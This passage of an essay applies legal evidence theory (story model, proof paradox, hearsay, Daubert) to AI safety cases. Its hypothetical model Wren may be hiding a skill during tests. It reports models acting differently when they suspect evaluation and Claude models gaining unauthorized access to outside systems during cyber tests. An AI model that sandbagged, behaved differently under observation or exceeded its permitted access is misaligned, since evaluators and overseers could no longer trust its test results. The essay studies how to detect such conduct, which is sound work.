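Steve Barrett and colleagues tried out one approach on frontier AI in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). Following Bloomfield and Rushby, they check the logic of the argument before giving a probability to each claim at the bottom of it. They then combine these probabilities up through the argument in two ways. The product method multiplies them, which assumes the claims are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds up the doubts (1 minus each probability) and subtracts the total from 1, which gives the lowest value that any pattern of dependence allows.

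They tried both methods on the claim about taking a model offline within seven days. For illustration, they gave the three main subclaims probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. After allowing for the side-claims, the product method gave 0.2 and the sum-of-doubts method gave 0. The two methods nearly agree when every part is close to certain, but few claims about new AI systems are that certain.

Barrett and colleagues got the starting probabilities from their Delphi panel of fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small language model. They gave the copies roles such as economist or policy analyst, asked for estimates, showed them a summary of the answers and asked again, for up to five rounds. They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. Its probabilities matched the actual frequency of events more closely than those of the site's human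 forecasters.

The panel then estimated how likely eight concerns about the 2024 cyber template were to prove correct. It gave 67% to the concern that developers have a reason to avoid shutting a model down, and 19% to the concern that a model might scheme to get around extra training. Over ten runs, the estimates typically varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

That consistency is weak evidence of accuracy. As Graydon and Holloway point out, a method that always reported medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable. The doubts ranged from undisclosed cyberattacks to biased testers, but seven of the panel's eight estimates fell between 62% and 73%, so the panel may hardly have distinguished between the doubts. The Metaculus questions also had definite answers, whereas nobody may ever learn whether a doubt about a safety case was right.

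Barrett and colleagues also acknowledge that adding any uncertain claim lowers the total, so a more thorough safety case tends to score worse. The user can correct for this by hand, but then the result depends on the user's judgment again. More practically, they propose using the numbers to decide which doubts to investigate first, based on how much removing each would raise confidence in the top claim and how much work it would take. Rough numbers are good enough for that, but not for deciding to release a dangerous model, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves recommend the calculation mainly for less critical systems.

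### How jurors build stories

According to the story model, developed by the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie, jurors turn the evidence into a story about what happened and choose the verdict that fits it best. Jurors don't seem to multiply probabilities. Pennington and Hastie based the model on studies like one described in a column from the University of Alaska's Geophysical Institute. They showed people who had been called for jury duty a film of a murder trial, re-enacted by actors, and then asked each person to explain their verdict.

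Hastie and Pennington (1996), in *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, describe what makes a juror accept a story. The story should cover most of the evidence and be coherent, meaning it doesn't contradict itself, matches what the juror knows about the world and has no important gaps, such as a missing motive. Jurors are more confident in a story if it is the only coherent one.

Two further experiments tested the model. In one, people read 119 statements from a trial and gave a verdict. According to OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011), those who voted guilty later recognized more statements from the prosecution's story and claimed to remember more statements that followed from that story but had never been in the evidence. People who voted not guilty did the same with the defence's story. These results can't show whether the story led to the verdict or the other way around.

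The other experiment comes closer to showing that stories affect verdicts. Pennington and Hastie kept the evidence the same but changed its order, so that one side's evidence followed the order of events and the other's came witness by witness. People tended to favour the side whose story was easier to put together. The experiments therefore explain how people reach verdicts, but they give little reason to think the verdicts are right.

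### Relative plausibility

Ronald Allen and another legal scholar, Michael Pardo, have built a theory of proof around explanations. In *Juridical Proof and the Best Explanation*, Pardo and Allen (2007) describe how people first think of possible explanations of the evidence, then choose the best. An explanation is better if it is consistent and simple, explains many different facts, fits what people already believe and doesn't need special assumptions. There is no formula for combining these qualities.

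How well a theory explains a fact depends on what the alternative is. Suppose a necklace turns up in a maid's pocket. If everyone agrees that somebody stole it, the theory that the maid is the thief explains the discovery well. If the question is whether she stole it or received it as a gift, the discovery hardly helps, because both theories explain it. Similarly, Wren's low scores are good evidence that it lacks the skill if the alternative is that it has the skill and tried, but poor evidence if the alternative is that it has the skill and held back.

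On this theory, proof beyond a reasonable doubt requires that there be a plausible account that includes every element of the crime and no plausible account consistent with innocence. The jury compares whole accounts, so it does not have to multiply the probabilities of the elements.

Scholars dispute whether this escapes the conjunction paradox. Schwartz and Sober argue that it does not, and the negligence example suggests why. An account with a probability of 0.42 may well be the most plausible one available but still probably false. Allen and Pardo's defence of the theory drew twenty published commentaries, to which they replied in *Clarifying relative plausibility*. Gelbach (2019), in *It's all relative*, agrees that the theory describes fact-finding well but considers it compatible with the leading probabilistic theories. Simon (2019), in *Thin empirics*, also tends to agree with the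 description, but complains that Allen and Pardo offer no data or testable hypotheses, and that the story model can't fill the gap.

### A rule for safety

A description of what juries do is not yet advice for anyone else. Still, *Relative plausibility and a prescriptive theory of evidence assessment* (2019) finds the theory a promising basis for such advice because the idea of an explanation is simple and natural. For a safety case, the rule might be:

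A system counts as safe only if the evidence fits a plausible account in which the system is safe and fits no plausible account in which it is dangerous.

Under this rule, Wren's reviewers would write out each dangerous account in full and ask how it copes with all the evidence.

| Account on which Wren is dangerous | Evidence it has to explain | What would help rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Wren has the skill, but the test software garbled its commands. | Novices who used Wren directly did no better than novices without it. | A model known to have the skill scores well with the same software. |
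| Wren has the skill, but held back. | Extra training on worked solutions stopped raising its scores. | The same training brings out the skill in models that testers have taught to hide it. |
| Wren can't break into a server, but writes very convincing phishing emails. | Nothing, because nobody tested this. | Wren does badly in a phishing test. |

The phishing account fits all the evidence and needs no unusual assumptions, so the safety case fails. Wren's chart showed the same weakness. The rule is more useful than the chart for assessing the suspicion that Wren held back, because the reviewers can treat that suspicion as a single account and judge how much they would have to assume to accept it.

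### Is "plausible" too vague?

The rule needs the word "plausible" because someone can always invent a dangerous account that fits the evidence. If every such account counted, courts could never convict anyone, nor could developers release anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a suspect whose DNA matches a stain at a crime scene. The defence can say that an unknown person with the same DNA profile left the stain, which would fully explain the match.

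But people disagree about what is plausible. In Simpson's trial, one defence story was that a racist detective had planted blood to frame him. A juror's view of that story would depend on what the juror already believed about the police. Hastie and Pennington use the story model to explain why jurors of different races might have judged the case differently, though they admit that their analysis is speculative. AI researchers similarly disagree about whether a model like Wren could hide a skill throughout its training.

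Numbers don't remove this problem. Wittlin's *Common problems of plausibility and probabilism* argues that both approaches lack an objective way to measure the strength of evidence. With the two invented sets of numbers for the twenty subclaims, for example, a reviewer would choose between 78% and 60% by deciding which seemed more plausible. Reviewers can limit the vagueness by writing down, before the tests, what result would rule out each dangerous account. A developer who got a different result could not then declare the account implausible anyway.

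A more serious weakness is that the probabilities of implausible accounts can add up. If ten separate dangerous accounts each have a 2% chance of being true, a reviewer might reasonably call every one implausible, but the chance that Wren is dangerous is 20%. Reviewers therefore need a rough probability for each account and a limit on the total that is stricter for graver harms. This brings back some of the numbers that the theory was supposed to avoid, though reviewers need only enough precision to tell whether the total is near the limit.

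### Accounts that nobody thought of

Pardo and Allen say that the possible explanations are generally limited only by the creativity of the people involved. This matters for safety because, under the rule, a reviewer with less imagination approves more systems. A trial has some protection against this, since a defence lawyer is paid to think of innocent explanations and jurors can construct their own. The philosopher Amalia Amaya suggests requiring fact-finders to be diligent in drawing up the list of explanations. Reviewers could adopt this by recording who searched for explanations in which the system is dangerous, for how long and with what access to the model.

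Calculating probabilities doesn't solve this problem either, because a subclaim that nobody thought to include can't lower the total. Either approach can at best reserve some probability for unlisted doubts, using a record like the one of 30 retested models.

Judging a case as a whole can also hide prejudice. The legal scholar William Twining, among others, has argued that a prejudiced belief is more likely to be noticed when people examine the evidence piece by piece. The false memories in Pennington and Hastie's experiment suggest that a reviewer who has accepted the developer's story may also remember tests that nobody ran. In another of their experiments, people who gave a single verdict at the end reasoned as the story model predicts, while people who gave an opinion after each block of evidence adjusted it step by step. Reviewers could therefore record a judgment on each item of evidence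 before they compare whole accounts.

The experiment on the order of evidence suggests that a reviewer who suspects Wren is dangerous should write out an account of the danger as a continuous story. A safety case usually presents the developer's account from beginning to end and scatters the doubts about it through comments and footnotes, which gives the developer the same advantage that an orderly story had with the mock jurors.

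## Evidence the law distrusts: bare statistics, hearsay and untested experts

Charts, probabilities and stories are ways to weigh evidence that a court has already agreed to consider. Courts are wary of some kinds of evidence even before weighing them. They hesitate to decide a case on statistics alone, usually refuse second-hand reports, and require experts to show that their methods work. A safety case for an AI model is likely to rely on similar evidence, such as failure rates, summaries of tests that few people have seen, and the judgment of specialists in a very young field.

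### The bus and the prison yard

A recklessly driven bus injures a pedestrian in the dark. He cannot tell which company owned it, but the Blue Bus Company owns 75% of the buses in town and the Red Bus Company owns the rest. With no other evidence, the probability that a blue bus hit him is 0.75, well above the 0.5 that a civil claim requires. Most lawyers would still say he has not proved his claim. A Massachusetts court took the same view in 1945, in the case that inspired the example.

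The criminal version comes from the legal scholar Charles Nesson. In a prison yard, 24 of 25 identically dressed prisoners kill a guard while the other hides in a shed. The only witness is too far away to tell them apart. If prosecutors charge one of the 25 at random, the probability that he is guilty is 24 ÷ 25, or 0.96. That is higher than the 0.95 that writers often suggest as the threshold for proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but there is wide agreement that the court must acquit him.

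Philosophers call this the proof paradox, and it can arise in AI safety cases too. Suppose that 24 of the last 25 small language models turned out to be harmless, and Wren's developer offers this record as its entire safety case. If nothing sets Wren apart from those models, the probability that it is harmless is again 0.96, but any reviewer would ask whether someone had tested Wren.

### Why a high probability may not be enough

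One explanation of the paradox is that the evidence would have been the same if the claim were false. Blue Bus would own 75% of the buses whichever bus hit the pedestrian. Philosophers say that a verdict based on this figure lacks sensitivity, meaning that the court would have reached the same verdict even if that verdict were wrong. Some legal scholars make the point with likelihood ratios. The company's share gives starting odds of 3 to 1 that the bus was blue, but nothing about the accident changes those odds, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that others dispute this ratio. Christian Dahlman argues that it is well above 1 under plausible assumptions, and Marcello Di Bello argues that it is strictly unknown.

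The record of 24 harmless models has the same weakness, because it would exist whether or not Wren was dangerous. Wren's own low scores are better evidence, since a model with the skill would probably have scored higher.

Ross points out in *Recent Work on the Proof Paradox* that requiring complete sensitivity is too demanding. A court may act properly when it convicts someone on the word of many convincing eyewitnesses, even if they all happened to be mistaken, yet that verdict would fail a strict sensitivity test. Safety reviewers should therefore treat sensitivity as a matter of degree and ask how likely the developer would have been to get the same evidence if the model were dangerous (the denominator of the likelihood ratio).

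The philosopher Martin Smith instead argues that courts should rely only on evidence that calls for an explanation if it misleads them. If a witness with good eyesight swore that the bus was blue and it turned out to be red, something must have gone wrong. She may have lied, or the street lights may have changed how the colour looked. The statistics about the buses don't meet this standard, because a quarter of the buses are red and nobody would have to explain why this one was.

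The record of 25 models fails this test too, since nobody would have to explain why Wren was the one dangerous model. But if Wren turned out to have the skill after failing 95 of 100 tasks, there would have to be an explanation, such as faulty software or refusals. These explanations are defeaters, so a reviewer can look for them before the release.

Smith's test may be too strict. It would exclude a DNA match, because unrelated people occasionally match by coincidence, and Di Bello worries that it would exclude fingerprints as well. It would also exclude much ordinary testing. A coding assistant that wrongly deletes a file in one of every 1,000 sessions, on average, has a 37% chance of completing 1,000 sessions without a wrongful deletion, and that result would need no special explanation.

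A third explanation is that the pedestrian has gathered too little evidence. The economist John Maynard Keynes observed in 1921 that new evidence may raise or lower the probability of a conclusion, but always increases what he called its weight. The pedestrian could have asked for timetables or drivers' records, and a court may find it suspicious that he offers only a market share. This explanation works less well for the prison yard, where there is no more evidence to find.

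For AI evaluations, completeness is probably the most useful of these ideas, because a developer can nearly always run another test. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated could solve. METR concluded that it would need more hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged the model "likely unable" to fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but readers could see that this judgment did not rest on the test scores alone.

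If a party fails to produce evidence, a jury could assume that the evidence would have hurt that party. The legal scholar Dale Nance objects that this is arbitrary when nobody knows what the missing evidence contains. Nance would have the judge order the party to produce it, and rule against the party on that point if it doesn't. Wren's reviewers could likewise ask for the missing phishing test and treat the claim about phishing as unproved until they had the result, instead of guessing how Wren would score.

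Another argument against relying on bare statistics is that it weakens the incentive to be careful. If Blue Bus will lose every such lawsuit because of its market share, it has less reason to drive carefully. Similarly, a developer who could win approval by citing other companies' harmless models would have little reason to test its own.

### What 1,000 clean runs can show

Some scholars think courts should accept bare statistics. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, argues that a trial is mainly a search for the truth, and that ignoring accurate evidence harms the victims of crimes and accidents. Krauss also quotes a remark by the judge Richard Posner: "All evidence is probabilistic—statistical evidence merely explicitly so." Philosophers may be right that statistics cannot give a jury knowledge, but Krauss thinks they have not shown that a jury needs knowledge.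 The instructions that four federal appeal courts suggest for civil juries do not mention knowledge.

Courts already rely on statistics when the alternative is to leave victims with nothing. Asbestos can cause disease decades after exposure, and if the worker had several employers, nobody can establish whose asbestos was responsible. British courts have accepted statistics about the added risk as enough to hold an employer liable. Some American courts have divided liability for a harmful drug among its makers by market share, which is close to making Blue Bus pay. Some have also upheld convictions based almost entirely on a DNA match from a database.

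Safety engineers have an even better reason to use statistics. A reviewer often wants to know how frequently a system will fail over many future uses, and a well-measured failure rate is direct evidence of that. The court in the bus case wants to know which bus hit one pedestrian, so a market share is only indirect evidence.

Suppose Wren's developer also sells it as a coding assistant, and tests whether it deletes files that users have told it to keep. It does not do so in any of 1,000 runs. If the true failure rate is *p*, and the runs are independent, the probability of this result is:

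(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰

This equals 0.05 when *p* is about 0.003, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. As a rule of thumb, the limit after clean runs is 3 divided by the number of runs. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 wrongful deletions in a million sessions. The developer would need about three million clean runs to support a limit of one in a million.

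The 95% means that if the rate were 0.3% or higher, a result this good would occur at most 5% of the time. Reading it as a 5% chance that the rate is that high is the kind of mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy. The starting odds also matter, as with the type A blood in Lempert's example, so a reviewer who already had good reason to expect trouble from Wren should be less than 95% confident that the rate is below 0.3%.

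More runs don't help if a dangerous model would have passed them too. Some models act differently when they suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says that Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reported internal signs in 43% of audit transcripts that the model had treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice. cheema objects that the company gave little or no estimate of how the behaviour changed. If a model would delete files in real use but never under test, 1,000 clean runs give a likelihood ratio of at most 1 to 1 in favour of its safety.

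### The reference class problem

The limit of 0.3% applies only to situations like those in the test, and deciding which situations are similar enough is the reference class problem. Blue Bus owns 75% of the buses in town, but Red Bus might run most of the buses on that street, or most of the night buses. Similarly, a man who smokes and exercises belongs to both the class of smokers, which has a high rate of lung cancer, and the class of people who exercise, which has a low rate.

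The problem affected the sentencing of Charles Shonubi, whom officers arrested at a New York airport in 1991 with 427.4 grams of heroin in 103 swallowed balloons. He had made seven earlier trips, and the prosecution wanted the sentence to reflect what he had probably carried on those too. Its expert used data on 117 other Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport, and calculated a 99% probability that he had brought in at least 2,090.2 grams before his last trip. Another expert objected that smugglers may carry more as they gain experience, so the data might overstate what Shonubi had carried as a beginner. Nobody could check this, because the records didn't say how many trips the other smugglers had made. (Shonubi also collected tolls on a bridge, but nobody proposed estimating the amount from other toll collectors.)

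Wren's developer could make a similar mistake. Suppose all 1,000 test runs were short, but 5% of real sessions last for hours, and Wren wrongly deletes a file in 20% of those. No number of short runs would reveal these failures, but they make Wren's overall failure rate at least 0.05 × 0.20, or 1%, which is more than three times the limit that the developer calculated.

The mathematician James Franklin suggests defining the class by every feature that the data show to be relevant. A developer could compare its tests with records of actual use, by session length, language and available tools, and run separate tests wherever the two differ. This works only for features that someone has recorded. The developer should also report several failure rates instead of one average. DNA experts already do something similar when they give a profile's frequency in several ethnic groups, because they don't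 know which group the criminal belonged to.

The reviewer should pay most attention to the worst rate among the situations that matter. Always using the worst class of situations would go too far, because a critic could define a class so narrowly that it contained only a single failure.

The legal scholar Mike Redmayne pointed out that the reference class problem affects any kind of evidence. An eyewitness, for example, belongs both to the class of people who give detailed descriptions and to the class of nervous people, and one class may be more reliable than the other. The problem is therefore not a reason to prefer an expert's impression to a failure rate, and the choice of class is easier to see when the evidence is a number.

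### Hearsay and the developer's summary

Under the rule against hearsay, a witness generally may not report what someone said outside court to prove that it was true. The rule concerns how a party uses the statement. A man who claims he committed a crime under duress may testify that someone threatened to kill him, because the question is what he heard and feared, not whether the statement was true.

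The Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought that admitting hearsay would be "a great temptation to indolent judges" and would encourage fraud, because nobody could test or contradict the original speaker. Later scholars have added that the rule against hearsay pushes lawyers to find first-hand evidence, and that it keeps verdicts from being discredited if the speaker later turns up and denies what was reported. On one historical account, judges also wanted to protect inexperienced jurors from evidence they might overrate.

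The philosopher Jeremy Bentham opposed nearly all rules that keep relevant evidence from a court, because they make it harder to find the truth. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer replies that people who judge each piece of hearsay separately may make more mistakes than people who exclude it all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that there is no strong empirical evidence for Schauer's claim.

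A developer's summary of its own tests resembles hearsay if reviewers cannot see the transcripts or question the testers. Reviewers without that access have no good way to apply Schum's tests of a witness's truthfulness, objectivity and ability to observe. The risk that jurors will misjudge hearsay is a weak reason for caution when the readers are specialists, but the lack of cross-examination matters as much as it does in court.

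Outside reviews can also depend on the developer's evidence. In September, METR (2026) published a preliminary assessment of how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research. It relied mainly on what METR knew about earlier models and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could edit the text, and METR approved the final version. In its system card, Anthropic then wrote that METR's testing had "produced findings consistent with this assessment". METR disclosed its methods, but someone who read only Anthropic's sentence could mistake METR for a fully independent second witness, when much of its evidence had come from Anthropic.

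Even an honest summary can leave out something important. On July 30, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, the company found that its search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious. Anthropic found the gap because it was preparing records for an outsider, just as a witness who expects cross-examination may check her notes and find a mistake.

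American courts usually exempt routine business records from the hearsay rule, because the businesses themselves depend on them. This exception would suit safety cases. In 1943 the Supreme Court refused to apply it to a railway's record of an interview with a train driver after an accident, since such a record was mainly useful "in litigating, not in railroading". A log that test software writes automatically is closer to a routine record, while a summary that a developer writes to justify a release is closer to the interview record. Someone must still show that the log is complete.

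Reviewers should not ignore summaries altogether. Stephen conceded that a police officer who refused to listen to hearsay would be negligent, because hearsay can lead to better evidence. Wren's reviewers could use the summary to decide which transcripts to read, choose a sample themselves and question the engineer who exported the logs.

Some test records must stay confidential, such as those that describe how to make a weapon. The developer can show them to a reviewer it does not control, and the public then has to rely on that reviewer's word. This is still second-hand evidence, but it comes from someone who has seen the records and has less reason than the developer to want the system released. In November, METR (2026) referred readers of its brief evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2 to a separate assessment of research at Anthropic, for which it had used much more internal information. Anyone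 who publishes a review should similarly disclose how much the reviewer saw, who chose it, and whether the developer could change the text.

### Experts and the Daubert factors

An ordinary witness mostly testifies to what she perceived, but an expert may give an opinion on matters that jurors cannot judge for themselves. For much of the twentieth century, American courts asked whether an expert's method had gained general acceptance in its field. This test came from a 1923 decision that rejected evidence from an early lie detector. In 1993 the Supreme Court replaced it for federal courts in Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, a dispute about whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The Court told trial judges to check that an expert's method is reliable, and suggested what lawyers usually count as five factors, none of which is decisive by itself.

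The factors would apply as follows to the method behind Wren's evaluation, which is to infer that a model lacks a skill when it scores low even after thorough coaching.

| Daubert factor | Wren's evaluation |
|---|---|
| Can people test the method, and have they done so? | They can, by giving the testers models that are known to have the skill, including some that hide it. The developer has retested 30 older models but has not run a blind trial. |
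| Have other specialists reviewed it in print? | No. Publishing the tasks could let future models train on the answers, but the developer could publish the method and show the tasks to reviewers in confidence. |
| What is its error rate? | About 3 in 30, and perhaps higher, going by those retests. |
| Do standards control how people use it? | No outside standard does. The test team chose the tools, the number of attempts and when to stop coaching. |
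| Does the field generally accept it? | Many evaluators use similar tests, but a good number of them work for companies that want to release models. |

The error rate is the most informative factor, because it directly affects the likelihood ratio. Fingerprint examiners testified for most of a century before researchers measured how often they were wrong. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology concluded that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 according to one study and 1 in 18 according to another. Fingerprints are still useful evidence at those rates, but jurors who think examiners never make mistakes will give a match too much weight. Wren's tests are also useful even if they are sometimes wrong, but anyone who thinks they are never wrong will give their results too much weight.

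Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now sets the requirements for expert testimony in federal courts. An amendment in December 2023 made explicit that the side offering an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions. The expert's knowledge must help the fact-finder, the testimony must rest on sufficient facts or data, the methods must be reliable, and the opinion must reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case.

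The three security experts stated that Wren's test tasks require the same skills as real attacks. Their knowledge would help a reviewer who has never broken into a server. Whether they had enough data depends on how many of the 100 tasks they examined and who selected those tasks. If they listed the skills used in a range of known attacks and looked for each one in the tasks, they had a method that others could check. If they relied on a general impression, their conclusion would be hard to defend.

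The last condition may be the hardest to meet. If the experts studied attacks on small businesses, they can say that the tasks cover the skills needed for those attacks, but not for attacks on a power grid. The 2023 amendment reworded this condition to discourage experts from claiming more than their methods support. The Supreme Court had already said in 1997 that a judge may reject an expert's opinion if the gap between it and the data is too great.

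The committee behind the 2023 amendment found that many judges had applied these tests wrongly by leaving juries to decide whether an expert had enough data or had applied a method properly. Scholars also complain that judges are stricter with experts for injured people who sue companies than with forensic experts for the prosecution. In 2009 a committee of the National Academies reported that DNA analysis was the only forensic method rigorously shown to consistently link a trace to a particular person. Courts had been admitting evidence from other methods for decades, largely because earlier courts had done so.

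Many judges also lack the training for the task. A survey of 400 state judges, published by Sophia Gatowski and colleagues in 2001, found that very few could clearly explain what an error rate was or what it meant for a theory to be falsifiable. The philosopher Susan Haack objects that judges who examine studies one at a time may exclude several weak studies that together would support the expert's conclusion.

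AI evaluators could repeat the mistakes made with forensic evidence by trusting a benchmark because everyone uses it, without ever learning how often it misses a dangerous ability. Developers should therefore have to show that a test is reliable before anyone counts its result as evidence of safety. The problem Haack describes is easier to avoid in a safety review than in court, because reviewers can keep a weak result on file, give it little weight and see whether other evidence supports it.

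Reviewers should be less strict about evidence of danger. Suppose an outsider reports that Wren broke into a server during an informal experiment whose method is unpublished and has no known error rate. A judge might well exclude the outsider's testimony, but Wren's developer should try to repeat the experiment before releasing the model.

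## Bias in arguing for safety, and review by opponents

A developer who has to argue that Wren is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, just as a lawyer looks for evidence that helps the client. The developer can then produce a one-sided safety case without lying. For example, a sound test can still mislead a reviewer if the developer picked it from several because it gave a favorable result. Confirmation bias of this kind is probably the most serious objection to relying on an argument written by an interested party.

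Suppose Wren's test team tries five versions of a test, with different instructions and time limits. The safety case reports only one version, which Wren failed, because the team sincerely thinks that version is the best. In the earlier calculation, a model with the skill failed a sound test with probability 0.10. If the five versions are independent, such a model would fail at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 0.41, while a model without the skill would almost certainly fail at least one. If the team would have reported whichever version Wren failed, the likelihood ratio is about 2.4 to 1 instead of 9.5 to 1. A reviewer who began at even odds should be 71% sure that Wren lacks the skill, but one who knows about only the reported version will be 90% sure.

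### The Nimrod safety case

On September 2, 2006, Nimrod XV230, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and reached a very hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, finished in 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

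The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases of the work, and a project team at the Ministry of Defence carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that people in these organisations widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. BAE left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and deliberately did not tell its customer how many. The fire hazard that destroyed XV230 was one of these, and the ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". QinetiQ approved BAE's work without reading any of its reports.

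Thirty years of flying was evidence that the Nimrod was safe, but the aircraft had changed over that time. Engineers had permanently added the refuelling system in about 1989, the fleet was ageing, and the RAF had been using it more heavily since the late 1990s. The record also contained warnings. Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s, and a hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004. Someone who already believes an aircraft is safe can treat each leak it survives as further proof of its safety.

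Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, lists twelve faults that he found in military safety cases generally. One is that the safety cases were "self-fulfilling" prophecies, which argued that an aircraft was safe instead of examining why it might not be. They also tended to give the answer that the customer or designer wanted. Several other faults made this bias harder to catch. Outside consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote long, repetitive documents, partly to justify their invoices. Auditors checked whether the authors had followed the process, not whether the safety case was right. The crews and engineers at the Nimrod's base took no part, and few even knew that a safety case existed. Witnesses at the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999 had already made similar complaints about safety cases for railways.

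Critics of safety cases often cite the loss of Nimrod XV230. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*, for example, says the accident report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor. But Haddon-Cave blamed the way people had prepared the Nimrod's safety case. He concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss, and he called the method "invaluable".

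He wanted to rename the documents "Risk Cases", make them much shorter, and have them argue that "the risks are controlled" rather than that the system is safe. He also wanted the armed forces or their regulator to write them instead of industry, with a major role for front-line crews. AI developers can't simply copy that last reform. Moving the work in-house brought it closer to the people who flew in the aircraft, but an AI company that writes its safety case in-house leaves the work with the people who sell the model.

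### Leveson's critique

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to the method itself. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) and other work, she has argued that people who set out to prove a system safe will focus on evidence that it is, and will interpret unclear results in its favour. Someone can always make an argument that a system is safe, whether or not it is. She wants engineers to try to show that the system is unsafe.

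Hawkins identifies two further complaints that match Haddon-Cave's: engineers often write the safety case after finishing the design, and they often see it as a document to file. Writing it late makes confirmation bias worse, because by then a serious fault is expensive to fix and nobody wants to find one.

The bias may also spread to the regulator. Andrew Rae, a safety researcher, summarized Leveson as saying that regulators who read a developer's argument fall into the developer's way of thinking instead of opposing it. In *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2014) asked in reply why the specialists who approve civil aircraft designs don't suffer badly from the same bias. In another thread, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, a contributor reported that some companies submit the same material under both systems, and that assessors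 who work with safety cases showed no systematic bias.

These replies are only impressions, and assessors' bias is hard to detect by watching them work. But the replies suggest that confirmation bias is not limited to safety cases. A company that has to show it followed a list of rules also has a reason to look for signs that it did. Leveson's objection therefore counts more against letting the applicant's argument be the only one than against written arguments in general.

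In the same discussion, *NYTimes*, Squair (2014) similarly concluded that a safety case is a hypothesis, which someone should challenge with independent methods and evidence before anyone accepts it. In Hawkins's method, the people writing the safety case propose one layer of the argument, look for reasons why it might fail, and deal with them before going on to the next layer. An independent reviewer then examines the result. Challenging each layer as it is written should catch some problems while the design can still change, though the first people to challenge a layer are the ones who proposed it.

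### Do safety cases work?

Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006), in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, studied three safety cases from industry and judged that logical fallacies were common in them and followed recurring themes. Three cases are too few to give a rate for industry as a whole, and a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is bad. The study does show that writing the reasoning down does not guarantee that it is good. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, and says researchers have shown that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case without confirmation bias.

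Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021), in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, agree with Buhl and colleagues that there is little evidence of whether safety cases make systems safer. The main study of their effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and reports of successful projects are "little more than detailed anecdotes". This judgment is more convincing because all three work at the University of York, where GSN was developed. They reject some criticisms for resting on false premises, such as that engineers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but they take the risk of confirmation bias seriously.

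Habli and colleagues point out that almost every other safety method has the same lack of evidence. They think the useful question is whether safety cases do more good than other ways of spending the same money, such as following detailed standards for a particular industry. A direct comparison would be very expensive, because a company would have to do the same safety work twice. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) found that researchers knew little even about what safety experts thought of the method.

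An experiment would be cheaper with AI models, because a developer can copy them. Researchers could train a dangerous skill into some copies of a small model, mix these with harmless copies, and give them to many teams of evaluators. Half the teams would try to write a safety case, and half would write a neutral report on the risks. The difference in how many dangerous copies the two halves missed would be a direct, if artificial, measure of how much arguing for safety distorts judgment.

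### Risk reports as an alternative

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wants AI companies to publish risk reports instead of concentrating on safety cases. In *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* (2025), he says a risk report should collect all the significant evidence about the danger, including incidents, broken commitments, employee interviews, and areas where the evidence is too weak to rule out a risk. The report need not conclude how large the risk is.

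Greenblatt's main reason is psychological. Researchers who have to write a safety case start thinking about why the model is safe. The company would probably release the model even if they couldn't make the case, so they are under pressure to make the company look good. He admits that a company could also press people writing a risk report to play down their concerns, but at least their stated task would be to give the strongest arguments on both sides.

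Greenblatt considers an objection based on the burden of proof. AI companies can hide unfavourable evidence or avoid looking for it. The resulting lack of evidence looks like a reason to stop if the company has to show safety, but like permission to continue if the public is waiting for a report to show danger. Greenblatt agrees that developers should have the burden, but he expects that in practice they would write bad safety cases, and that pointing out the flaws would not be enough to get anyone to stop the developers. He still wants developers to say openly when they can no longer make a convincing argument for safety, and perhaps to include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticize.

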